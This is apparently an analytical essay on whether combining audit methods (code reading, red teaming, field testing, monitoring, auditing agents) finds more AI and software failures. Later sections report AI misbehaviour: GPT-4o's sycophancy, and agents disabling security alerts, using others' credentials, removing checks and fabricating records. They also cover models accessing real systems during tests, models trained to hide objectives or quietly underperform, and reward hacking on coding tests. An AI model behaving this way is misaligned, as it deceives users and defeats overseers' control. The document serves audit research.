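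When researchers plant failures, or use a system whose failures they have already recorded, they have a list of the failures a perfect audit would find. They can then calculate the share that each method misses, which they cannot do with the previous design. Matching reports to failures is also easier, because each report either describes a failure on the list or doesn't.

In *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies* (1985, later a journal article, 1987), Basili and Selby had 74 people, 42 students and 32 professionals, look for faults in small programs. Most of the professionals wrote satellite support software for NASA or a contractor. The four programs contained 34 known faults in total, some made by the original programmers and others added by the experimenters. Each person examined three programs, using a different technique on each. In code reading, they worked out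 what the program did from its source code, without running it, and compared this with the specification. In functional testing, they chose inputs from the specification and ran the program without seeing the code. In structural testing, they studied the code and chose inputs that would execute every statement.

| Average faults found per program | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
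|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.09 | 4.47 | 3.25 |
| 29 students, 1982 | 4.10 | 4.45 | 3.28 |
| 13 students, 1983 | 3.00 | 3.77 | 3.08 |

The best technique appears to have depended on who used it. Among the professionals, code reading found the most faults and functional testing came second. Code readers also found faults fastest, at 3.33 per hour compared with about 1.8 for either kind of testing. The professionals had mostly used functional testing before and believed it was the most effective. In the larger student group, code reading and functional testing did equally well and structural testing did worse. In the smaller student group, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance.

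Because the faults were known, Basili and Selby could also compare the share of faults testers thought they had found with the share they had actually found. The professionals estimated 75% but had found 50%. Functional testers' estimates bore no relation to their results. The experimenters had secretly recorded every input, so they could tell whether a tester missed a fault because the inputs didn't expose it or because the tester didn't notice it in the output. In the two kinds of testing, the inputs made about 68% of the faults visible in the output, and the testers noticed about 70% of those. An auditor who adds a method that provokes more failures but relies on the same people to recognise them addresses only the first problem.

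The techniques were best at finding different kinds of faults. Code readers found nearly half of the faults in how parts of a program connect, while each kind of testing found less than a third. Functional testers did best on faults that sent the program down the wrong path. This suggests that combining techniques would work well, but nobody in the experiment used two techniques on the same program.

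*Comparing and Combining Software Defect Detection Techniques* (Wood, Roper and colleagues, 1997) examined combinations of techniques in a replication. According to *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques* (Roper, Wood and Miller), 47 students applied code reading, functional testing and a stricter form of structural testing to small C programs. The three techniques were broadly similar in effectiveness, their ranking depended on the program and its faults, and combinations found considerably more faults than any technique alone.

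This directly supports the added-method claim, but how it bears on the equal-effort claim depends on what the combination is compared with. If each person applies one technique to a program, a combination of three techniques pools the work of three people. The fair comparison is with three people who all use the same technique, since three code readers will also find more than one reader does. Littlewood and colleagues made this kind of comparison between mixed pairs and pairs of checkers or pairs of testers, and the mixed pairs had a modest advantage.

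Experiments of this kind don't show whether the known failures resemble the undiscovered ones. Treating the list of known failures as complete is also risky. Elder and colleagues warn that a report that looks like a false alarm when compared with a benchmark may be a real vulnerability that the benchmark's makers missed. Such mistakes are especially likely to lower the score of an unfamiliar method.

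### Assigning testers at random

The most direct test of the equal-effort claim is a randomised experiment. The supermarket could recruit 90 testers and give each of them ten hours with the meal planner. A random third would spend all ten hours on red teaming, another third on realistic meal planning, and the rest would spend five hours on each. Judges who did not know which group each report came from would then decide which reports were genuine and which described the same failure. Random assignment spreads the Wildcards among the groups, and equal hours ensure that the mixed group does not find more failures simply because it worked longer.

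A study of two combined methods needs a comparison group for each method alone, because the mix can easily beat the worse method just by including some of the better one. In a 1978 experiment summarised by Basili and Selby, Hetzel compared functional testing, code reading, and a mixture of functional testing, structural testing and reading. The mixture did better than code reading but no better than functional testing alone. Without the functional testing group, the experiment would have seemed to show that combining methods helps.

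Researchers can also randomise the way a team divides its work. *Comparing Detection Methods for Software Requirements Inspections* describes an experiment in which professionals searched a written specification for faults. In some teams the reviewers read as they saw fit or followed a checklist, and in others each reviewer used a different systematic technique to search for a different class of fault. The teams with divided responsibilities found faults at a higher rate. Their reviewers also had more precise instructions, so it is hard to know how much of the difference came from dividing the work. Adding teams in which everyone used the same systematic technique would have helped to separate the two effects.

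Testers who switch methods carry over what they have learned. A red teamer who has spent five hours trying to provoke failures in a supermarket's meal planner will be more suspicious than an ordinary customer when using it to plan a family dinner. Gray and Salzman rightly treat this as a flaw when the question is which of two methods is better, and they criticise an experiment in which the same engineers used two methods on the same tasks. But if the question is whether a mix of methods beats one, this learning may be part of what the supermarket is paying for. A mix could also do badly because its testers had to learn two procedures in the time that others had for one. The result of such an experiment is specific to its budget, testers and system, and an audit with 1,000 hours may need to divide them differently from one with ten.

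### Comparing published audits

The remaining design requires no new testing. Researchers collect published audits, record how many methods each one used and how many failures it reported, and check whether the two are related. This design can test the across-audits claim using real audits of deployed systems. It cannot show how many failures the same auditor would have found with one fewer method, because audits that use more methods may also have larger budgets or examine riskier systems. The failure counts are also hard to compare, since auditors may count differently and outsiders rarely have enough detail to recount.

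### Estimating what nobody found

Auditors can try to estimate how many failures they have missed even when none were planted. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back, then count the marked fish in a second catch. Software engineers have used this technique, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many faults remain after an inspection.

Let n₁ and n₂ be the numbers of failures that two methods find, m the number they share, and N the unknown total. Suppose the field test is just as likely to find a failure that the red team found as one that it missed. Then the share of the field test's findings that are already on the red team's list, m/n₂, should be about the same as the red team's share of all failures, n₁/N. Setting the two equal gives

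N = n₁·n₂/m.

If one method finds 30 failures, another finds 20, and 10 are shared, the estimated total is 30 × 20/10 = 60. The auditors have found 40 of these, so an estimated 20 remain. If only 2 are shared, the estimate rises to 300, of which they have found 48. If they count causes instead, and the methods find 10 and 8 with 6 shared, the estimate is 10 × 8/6, or about 13, of which they have found 12. Depending on the rule for matching reports, the auditors have therefore found two-thirds of the failures, about a sixth, or nearly all of them. The estimate is also unstable when there are few matches. With 2 matches, one more would lower the estimate from 300 to 200, and one fewer would raise it to 600.

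Even with perfect matching, the estimate assumes that the methods find failures independently. Let a and b be the probabilities that the two methods find a given failure. For a large number of failures, the estimate comes out near

N × (average of a × average of b) / (average of a·b).

The fraction equals 1 if the chances of being found by the two methods are uncorrelated across failures. It is larger than 1 for specialised methods, which are good at finding different failures and so share few findings. In the earlier example with two types of failure, each method found half of one type and 5% of the other. If the chatbot has 50 failures of each type, each method finds 27.5 on average and they share 2.5, so the estimate is about 300, three times the true number. John and Mashyna's 18 and 37 interface problems, with 2 in common, would give an estimate of 333. This does not show that the interface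 had some 280 further problems, because a walkthrough and a user test may find different kinds of problem.

Shared blind spots, by contrast, make the estimate too low. Suppose that the supermarket's incomplete allergen list hides half of the 100 failures from both methods, and each method independently finds 60% of the other half, or 30 failures. They share 18, so the formula gives an estimate of 50, which is only the number of failures that the methods could detect. The auditors have found 42 distinct failures and believe that this is 84% of the total, when it is 42%.

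An audit can easily have both problems, and they may happen to cancel out. Auditors with three methods can calculate an estimate from each pair, and wide disagreement among the estimates suggests that the methods are not independent. Agreement does not show that they are independent, because a blind spot common to all three lowers every estimate. False findings make the estimate too high, because they lengthen one method's list but usually do not appear on the other's.

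### What changes when the system is AI

The programs in the older experiments generally repeated a failure when given the same input, so Jeffries and colleagues could discard reports they couldn't reproduce. A chatbot may give a safe recipe nineteen times and a dangerous one the twentieth, and the same rule would discard that real failure.

Variable outputs also make methods look more different than they are. Suppose each of many failures appears in 5% of the replies to a particular request, and two teams each send every request 20 times. A team sees a given failure with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. About 41% of the failures turn up for both teams and about 46% for only one. More than half of the failures they find are therefore unique to one team, even though both teams did the same thing. A comparison of red teaming with field testing needs at least one of them to be run twice,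 to show how many unique findings arise by chance.

It is also harder to tell whether two reports have the same cause in an AI system than in an ordinary program. A fault in a program is in particular lines of code, and two reports have the same cause if correcting those lines removes both failures. This test still works if the failures come from a broken recipe database. But if both failures disappear after the developer retrains the model, they may still have had different causes.

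Finally, Basili and Selby's testers had a specification of what each program should do. The supermarket may have no rule about whether its meal planner should give a very low-calorie diet to customers who ask for one. A dietitian reviewing the logs might call the diet a failure, while the customer in a field test might call it good service. Part of the difference between the two methods' lists would then come from disagreement about the requirements. The researchers could ask one panel to judge every report by the same standard, which would make the lists comparable but would also remove any finding that the panel did not recognise as a failure. The researchers may have added the method to get a different view of what counts as a failure.

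## Several methods applied to the same AI system

NIST's pilot evaluation, ARIA 0.1, applied model testing, red teaming and field testing to the same applications. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications. Each application attempted one or more of three tasks: discussing a television series without giving away the plot (TV Spoilers), suggesting food that suited the user's diet (Meal Planner), and giving factual travel advice (Pathfinder).

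Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues between testers and applications. They noted, for example, whether the application had violated a guardrail, a rule about what it should release or withhold. The red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires. NIST combined the labels and answers into the Contextual Robustness Index, which scores risk from 0 (lowest) to 10 (highest). NIST published example scores for three applications, each on a different task.

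| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Each application gets its highest score from a different method. An auditor using only model testing would have judged the travel planner almost risk-free, and one using only field testing would have had little reason to worry about the meal planner. However, these scores do not show that each method found failures the others missed.

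### What the ARIA scores measure

The scores are averages of answers about many aspects of a dialogue, not counts of failures. Application B's field testing score of 4.29 is the average of 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the testers. The testers' score was high because they found the application unhelpful, incomplete and unsatisfying. When NIST asked them whether the application had revealed spoilers, their answers scored 0.0, the lowest possible risk. On the annotators' question about guardrail violations, field testing scored 3.26, lower than model testing (5.00) and red teaming (5.40).

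NIST also scored the methods on different questions. The annotators answered five questions for all three methods, but the red teaming and field testing scores include further questions, such as whether the replies contained superfluous information. Averaging only the five shared questions gives these scores:

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
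| A, Pathfinder | 0.72 | 3.04 | 2.13 |
| B, TV Spoilers | 2.29 | 3.74 | 2.88 |
| C, Meal Planner | 6.30 | 3.41 | 2.84 |

Red teaming now scores highest for two applications, and field testing scores highest for none. The neat pattern in the published scores therefore depends partly on which questions NIST included for each method.

The amount of testing differed too. The model tests used only three listed prompts for TV Spoilers, five for Pathfinder and eight for Meal Planner. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the mathematics behind the index, reports that one engineer typically ran these tests, while 51 red teamers and 19 field testers gave their perceptions. Meal Planner's 6.30 is based on very few replies, and Greenberg and colleagues warn that its highest component scores come from small samples.

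They offer three possible explanations for the gap between the meal planner's model testing and field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the application may handle single automated prompts poorly, or the prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. The prompts give some reason to doubt the model testing. In one, the user says they had expected cheese among the ingredients, which makes little sense unless the application has already suggested a recipe. If the engineer's script sent that prompt by itself, a poor reply would reveal little about how the meal planner responds to customers.

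NIST rules out comparisons between the three applications because each attempted a different task. Comparisons between methods for one application are also uncertain because the scores have no measure of uncertainty. The travel planner's scores of 2.88 and 2.36 could easily differ by chance.

To test whether adding methods reveals more failures, researchers would need to know which guardrail violations each method found, but NIST published only totals for all methods and applications together. Annotators made 964 judgements on the guardrail question. They answered "yes" in 185 and "no" in 445, and made no determination in most of the rest. In a smaller set that NIST calls calibrated, they answered "yes" in 49 and "no" in 218. More than one judgement can concern the same dialogue, so the number of "yes" answers is not the number of distinct failures.

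The data for a better comparison may exist. NIST asked red teamers how many attacks they had tried and how many had succeeded, which could give a success rate. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* also describes plans to publish anonymised dialogues after each evaluation series. Researchers could use these dialogues to match violations across methods and calculate the overlap.

### Why an added method cannot lower the overall score

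In all three examples, the overall score equals the highest of the three method scores. This follows from the formula. Greenberg and colleagues list the summary function at the top of the index as "maximum". If the existing methods give scores s₁ to sₖ and a new one gives t, the overall score after the addition is

max(s₁, …, sₖ, t) ≥ max(s₁, …, sₖ).

Adding a method raises the overall score if that method's score is the highest, and otherwise changes nothing. Application B would have scored 3.55 instead of 4.29 without field testing, and the meal planner would have scored 3.39 instead of 6.30 without model testing. Adding field testing to the other two methods could not have made the meal planner look safer, however good the field results were.

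The total number of failures found can't fall when auditors add a method either, but it rises only if the new method finds a failure. A maximum score, by contrast, can rise through measurement error alone. If every method gives the same application a score of 2, 3 or 4 at random, with equal probability, the expected highest score is 3 with one method, 3.44 with two and 3.67 with three.

If NIST had used the average instead of the maximum, the meal planner's score would have fallen from about 4.85 with model testing and red teaming to 4.16 with all three methods. A maximum is reasonable for a warning, because good results from two methods shouldn't hide a serious problem that a third has found. But the higher overall scores are not evidence that more methods find more failures.

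### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, with a fault that several kinds of evaluation had failed to stop and that became clear within days. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. This breached OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy.

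OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that before the release, the offline evaluations, which run prepared datasets through the model, generally looked good, including those that tested behaviour. None of the evaluations used in release decisions tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related issues such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users.

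OpenAI also ran A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new model while the company compared ratings, preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. Expert testers who talked to the model did not explicitly report sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in its tone and style, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI had to decide whether these subjective remarks justified holding back the update. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. The company monitored usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night OpenAI changed the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

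The A/B tests may have counted the failure as an improvement. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the reward signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check, and it notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. The A/B tests then used the same kind of rating to judge the result. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better on such a test. More A/B testing with the same measures would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

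The failure that the earlier methods missed became clear only after release, when far more people used the model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's users at 500 million a week. Realistic use alone cannot explain the timing, because the A/B tests also involved real users. After release, however, users could describe the problem in their own words, and *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that they complained of an overly obsequious model. We cannot tell from this one case whether the complaints or the number of users revealed the failure.

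### Finding a failure and acting on it

Whether OpenAI's expert testers found the failure is debatable. A remark that a model feels slightly off doesn't identify a failure, so on a strict count every method used before the release missed it. OpenAI later concluded that the testers had been picking up on a blind spot in its other evaluations. On that view, hands-on testing caught a problem that the other methods missed, but the company released the model anyway. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

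A finding protects users only if somebody acts on it:

Pr[fixed before release] = Pr[found] × Pr[acted on, if found].

An extra method can raise the chance that an audit finds a failure but lower the chance that anyone acts on the finding. In the earlier example of the forgotten nut allergy, adding a field test raised the chance of finding the failure from 0.6 to 0.84. If the supermarket acted on 80% of findings when it had one list to read, but only 50% when it had two lists that disagreed, the chance that it would fix the failure before release would fall from 0.48 to 0.42.

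The second probability could fall if managers go by what most of the methods indicate. If one of three methods finds a failure, adding two methods that miss it reduces the share that found it to one in five. If a failure found by any one method is enough to block a release, adding methods cannot make a bad release more likely. But each added method produces its own false alarms, so the company will also hold back more good releases.

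OpenAI's decision looks more obviously wrong in hindsight than it did at the time. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that models often seem odd during development, that it is hard to identify what is off about them, and that relying on qualitative judgement feels risky. It estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of signals to check before the release. A developer that stopped whenever someone had a bad feeling about a model might release very little.

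After the rollback, OpenAI said it would include sycophancy evaluations in its release process and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, which should help it find failures. It also committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if the evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. That commitment is about how the company responds to findings, and it doesn't require adding any evaluation methods.

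### One message or a whole conversation

Many safety evaluations send a model one message and score the reply. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), which draws on the company's experience of designing, running and reporting such tests, recommends testing whole conversations. In a passage quoted in Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic argues that people extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may respond inappropriately by the fifth.

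Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes Anthropic's example of a romance scam, in which the user claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question may look harmless, but together the questions can reveal a plan to target vulnerable people. Anthropic has one AI model play the user and adapt to the replies of the model under test. The tested model fails if any of its replies is inappropriate.

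That rule makes a longer conversation more likely to fail even if escalation has no effect. If 5% of a model's replies are inappropriate regardless of what came before, a conversation with five replies fails with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. To show that conversations expose failures that single messages do not, a researcher has to compare each five-reply conversation with five separate messages. This is also the fair comparison for the equal-effort claim.

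*CompanionSafe* (2026), a study of AI companions, generates the same 1,300 dialogues separately at one, three, five and seven turns, with a simulated user who applies pressure. The number of test cases stays constant, but the longest version gives the model seven times as many chances to fail as the shortest. The AI judge marks which replies in each unsafe dialogue were unsafe, so a researcher could check whether late replies fail more often than early ones.

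Cisco, which sells security products, has published success rates for single-message and multi-message attacks on the same 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. According to CFO Dive, single-message attacks succeeded between 2% and 65% of the time, depending on the model, and multi-message attacks succeeded between 8% and 88% of the time. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) concludes that none of the models was safe enough to eliminate the risk from repeated attempts.

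Cisco reports that the success rates of single-message and multi-message attacks differed by more than 15 percentage points for eight of the 15 models, and that the more successful type varied by model. Against Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, single-message attacks succeeded 34.05% of the time, compared with 7.89% for multi-message attacks, the lowest multi-message rate in the group. An auditor who tested only multi-message attacks would have rated Nova 2 Lite the safest of the 15 and missed its weakness to single messages.

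Cisco's single-message and conversation tests used different attacks. If the conversations had only added messages to the single-message attacks, and an attack counted as successful when any reply was harmful, the conversations would have succeeded at least as often, apart from chance variation. Each test could expose a weakness that the other understated, which is good evidence that they are distinct methods. However, success rates do not measure how many distinct failures either test found, and Cisco's figures are for models, whereas a business that deploys one may add its own safeguards.

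A new method can also be a new set of criteria for the same replies. Kumari describes how a model that refuses every question about suicide can score well on a test that counts refusals. Anthropic treats a flat refusal to someone in crisis as a failure and recommends measuring unnecessary refusals alongside harmful compliance. An auditor could find new failures by applying this criterion to stored replies from an old test.

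### Monitoring and user reports

Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, explain why some failures are hard to find before release. Apart from the variability of AI outputs, they point out that a test environment cannot reproduce all the ways in which people will use a system. The report draws on three workshops and 87 papers, and it divides monitoring into six categories:

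- whether the system still works as intended
- whether its infrastructure provides a consistent service
- whether people find it transparent and of high quality
- whether it resists attacks and misuse
- whether it complies with regulations
- whether it has harmful or beneficial effects on a large scale

Several of these are hard to define as tests before release. For example, a supermarket might learn only after months of use that its customers have stopped reading ingredient labels because they trust the meal planner. Interaction between people and systems made up a larger share of workshop participants' comments than of the literature, which Rao and colleagues take as a possible sign that researchers have neglected the topic.

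The report collects expert opinion and published cases but does not measure how many failures monitoring finds that earlier tests missed. It also describes many reasons why monitoring falls short. Developers often do not know how people use their models unless the businesses that deploy them share this information. Activity logs may contain personal data that companies cannot legally pass on without consent, and employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Some participants were unsure what anyone should do after detecting an anomaly.

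User reports avoid some of these obstacles, because users can describe a failure without giving anyone access to the logs. Such reports can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. But a user has to notice the failure, object to it and take the trouble to report it. The form of the report also matters a great deal. In the GPT-4o case, user ratings in the A/B tests favoured the update, while complaints after the release helped to expose its fault.

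The ARIA pilot allows a small comparison between field testers and trained annotators who assessed the same dialogues. The field testers' answers about spoilers scored 0.0, while the annotators' answers about guardrail violations scored 3.26. Someone who hasn't watched a series may well fail to recognise a spoiler. The questions also differed, because the annotators' question included permitted information that the application had withheld.

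The number of reports is a poor measure of the number of failures, because many reports may be duplicates, and a lack of complaints may only mean that few people have used the feature. Public databases of AI incidents have similar problems. Rao and colleagues cite a finding that each database uses its own criteria, and one workshop participant observed that recorded incidents depend heavily on news coverage. Newsworthy failures are therefore more likely to be recorded than minor ones that inconvenience many people.

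Reviewing the logs of a finished test can produce new findings. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment, Anthropic reviewed stored transcripts of its own cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models were being tested and not serving customers, so this was not an audit of a deployed system. It is still a clear example of an added method finding more failures, because the evidence was already in the transcripts but went unnoticed until someone reviewed them for a different purpose.

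### Developers' comparisons on their own models

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes three methods the company uses to look for misalignment, or behaviour that departs from what the developer intended. They are fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models at work, and audits in which AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. Observation inside the company revealed an agent that had disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as covering monitoring notifications. The auditing agents found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user.

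These are useful examples of what different methods find, and OpenAI maintains that the three together give stronger evidence than any one alone. However, it does not list the failures by method, so more than one method may have found some of these examples. OpenAI also builds a new test when an audit exposes a gap in the fixed tests. A later comparison would show both methods finding the same failure, but not that the audit found it first.

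OpenAI also compared test results with behaviour in real use. Models that often engaged in metagaming, or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in similar test cases. This surprised the researchers, who had expected models to behave better when they knew someone was testing them. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so the results could be used to compare the models' safety, even though they were inaccurate estimates of how often each would misbehave.

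Anthropic compared an automated red-teaming system with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find ways around safeguards. Both targeted the classifiers that screen its models' conversations for content about biological weapons. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* explains that the automated system had to match or exceed the combined ability of all the bounty participants. The company compared it with bounties that ran from 20 April to 11 September 2026 and declared the goal met. But the comparison was about whether the internal findings were more substantial in total, so the automated system could have met this goal while missing some of what the outsiders found. To decide whether it could safely end the bounty, Anthropic would also need to know how many of the outsiders' discoveries the system had missed.

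## Tests with failures planted in advance

Planting failures lets auditors count the ones that every method missed, which an ordinary audit cannot do. The supermarket could put 20 faults into a copy of its meal planner and give it to auditors who don't know what they are. Suppose the red team finds 12 and the field test finds 8, with 4 in common. Together they find 16 and miss 4, or 20%. The red team alone misses 40% and the field test alone misses 60%, so if their misses were independent, we would expect both to miss 24% of the faults. The two methods complement each other slightly because they jointly miss fewer than that.

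Faults in a recipe database are easy to plant, but a fault in the model's own tendencies usually has to be trained in. Most of the recent evidence comes from researchers who have trained models to have such faults.

### An auditing game

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden tendency and checks that the model displays it. The team may also train the model not to reveal the tendency when asked. Other teams then investigate the model without knowing what they are looking for, and a judge compares their answers with the actual tendency.

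Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed this test in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 model to pursue high scores in training in ways its developers did not intend, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model detected the objective.

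That result shows that auditors can find a tendency a model has learned to hide. But with four teams and one planted tendency, it is hard to tell how much any technique contributed, since a team may win because of who is on it. Trying techniques individually provided some evidence about them. In a comment on Marks (2025), *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, a researcher named Roger thought that searching the training data by meaning had obviously helped a great deal with this model.

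Games with human players are also hard to repeat. Players can't play again once they know the answer, and Marks estimates that the model took 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work to build. In 2025 he thought he could make another of similar quality in 1.5 to 3 months.

### Replacing the human auditors with agents

An AI agent can play the same game many times, because each run starts with no memory of the last. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an investigator agent that could chat with the model used in the human game, search its training data and inspect its internal computations. The agent uncovered the model's hidden goal in 13% of single investigations. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

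The parallel agents had the same tools, so the increase came from making more attempts and combining them, not from a new method. With a 13% success rate per attempt, four independent attempts would have a 1 − 0.87⁴ = 43% chance of at least one success.

In the same game, Anthropic found that tools for inspecting the model's internals and searching its training data were key to winning. This supports adding them to an audit that relies on chat, if the auditor has the necessary access. Anthropic used this one game both to develop the agent and to test it, and acknowledges that the results may therefore be unrepresentative.

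A second agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel to look for any worrying behaviour. It produced many suspicious transcripts for a person to review, and found 7 of 10 planted tendencies this way. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a risk report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, adds that one of the three misses was a model that quietly underperformed at research, which an auditor could mistake for a lack of ability.

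A third agent built tests for behaviours that researchers had named in advance. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it, and most of the unsuccessful runs involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. The three agents' success rates can't be used to rank the methods, because finding an unknown goal is harder than writing a test for a known behaviour.

### Adding one tool at a time

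A technique can look indispensable in a test with only one planted tendency just because it suits that tendency. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used 14 tendencies and trained four versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B with each, mostly to compare tools across the resulting 56 models. One tendency was to flatter every user. Another was to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third was to give only positive feedback to people from Anthropic while treating everyone else normally.

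The researchers planted the tendency in half of the models with example conversations that displayed it, and in the other half with 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained every model not to confess. The weaker form of this training gave the model discreet replies to imitate, and the stronger form also penalised confessions. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' summary, models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts before the training not to confess and about 2% after its stronger form.

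The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model in all 13 set-ups, and in 12 of them it also had one other tool. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up, for a total of 896 investigations per set-up. After generating 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it had to stop and name up to ten possible tendencies. An investigation counted as a success if any of these was right, even if the rest were wrong.

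Three of the tools changed how the agent obtained text from the model. With text completion, the model continued a passage outside the chat format. With user sampling, it wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply. With prefilling, the agent chose the opening words of the reply and the model continued from there. Sheshadri and colleagues tested a plain version and a batch version of each tool. In the batch version, another AI model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts and ran them all at once.

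| Tool added to chat | Successful investigations |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| User sampling, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| Plain versions of these three | 34.5–35.0% |
| Reports from Petri, an automated red-teaming program | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering, which alters the model's internal computations to make it more candid | 22.3% |

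Adding a tool could raise the success rate by more than 20 percentage points, leave it unchanged or lower it by 13 points. The batch tools did best, but they outperformed the plain versions because they used the same technique with more, and more varied, prompts. Only the comparison between a plain tool and chat alone isolates the effect of the new technique, and the average gain there was zero.

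The averages combine very different results across target models. Against models trained on documents with the weaker concealment training, batch text completion succeeded 86.6% of the time. Against models trained on conversations with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse. An auditor who had tried the tools only on the easier models would have greatly overestimated how well they work on the harder ones.

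Some tools were decisive for finding particular tendencies. The agent almost never discovered through chat that a model favoured Anthropic's researchers, because it had no reason to pose as one. Batch user sampling had the model write users' messages, and some of these imaginary users claimed to work for Anthropic. The agent then made the same claim itself and saw that the model treated it differently. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 investigations of one such model and 14 of 16 of another. None of the tools for examining internal computations helped.

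In another case, a model expressed scepticism about AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. Chat alone exposed this in 1 of 16 investigations. Adding a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can label, raised this to 8 of 16. The features related to regulation and criticism of government, so the agent could ask about those topics. But two of the batch tools, which don't require access to the model's internals, each succeeded in 15 of 16.

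### What the results imply for a fixed budget

Petri's reports lowered the agent's average success rate but helped it identify some tendencies. In 41 of 64 investigations with the reports, the agent identified models that gave in to users who were wrong, compared with 17 with chat alone. It identified models that withheld information to protect animals in 37 investigations with the reports and 60 without.

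An auditor could investigate each model twice, once with Petri's reports and once only by chat. If misses are independent for a given tendency, at least one of the two investigations would succeed 85.5% of the time on average across these two tendencies. Using the reports both times would do only slightly worse, at 84.6%, while using only chat both times would achieve 72.8%.

This calculation makes the mix look better than it is, because Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these two tendencies for their contrast. It also treats the four models with each tendency as equally difficult and does not count the roughly 318 conversations that Petri held with every model before the investigator began.

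Roger expects a technique to succeed either almost never or almost always against a given planted model. If he is right, the case for mixing techniques is much stronger, because an auditor gains almost nothing by repeating one that has failed. The 8 successes in 16 with the sparse autoencoder don't fit this pattern, but they come from a weak agent whose results vary from run to run.

### Why a good tool may not help the investigator

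Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator agent. They ran each tool on a standard set of inputs and asked an AI model either to guess the tendency from the outputs or to judge whether the outputs contained strong evidence of it. Sheshadri and colleagues found three reasons why some tools that did well in these tests did not help the agent.

First, the agent neglected tools that could have helped. In two-thirds of the investigations where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it. When it could prefill the model's response, it often supplied opening words that the model would probably have chosen anyway. The batch versions partly solved this problem by generating varied inputs for the agent.

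Tools also distracted the agent. After reading Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as with chat alone. In half of these investigations, it used its remaining questions to check ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. Honesty steering often made models admit to misbehaviour they did not have, and the agent pursued these false leads. On the models that were trained on documents and had the weaker concealment training, Petri's reports lowered the agent's success rate by 5 percentage points and honesty steering lowered it by 11.

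Finally, the agent sometimes had the evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers the tests expected. The sparse autoencoder revealed features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the cheating. In another case, Petri's summaries described a model that became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Basili and Selby's human testers similarly overlooked about 30% of the faults that their own tests had made visible.

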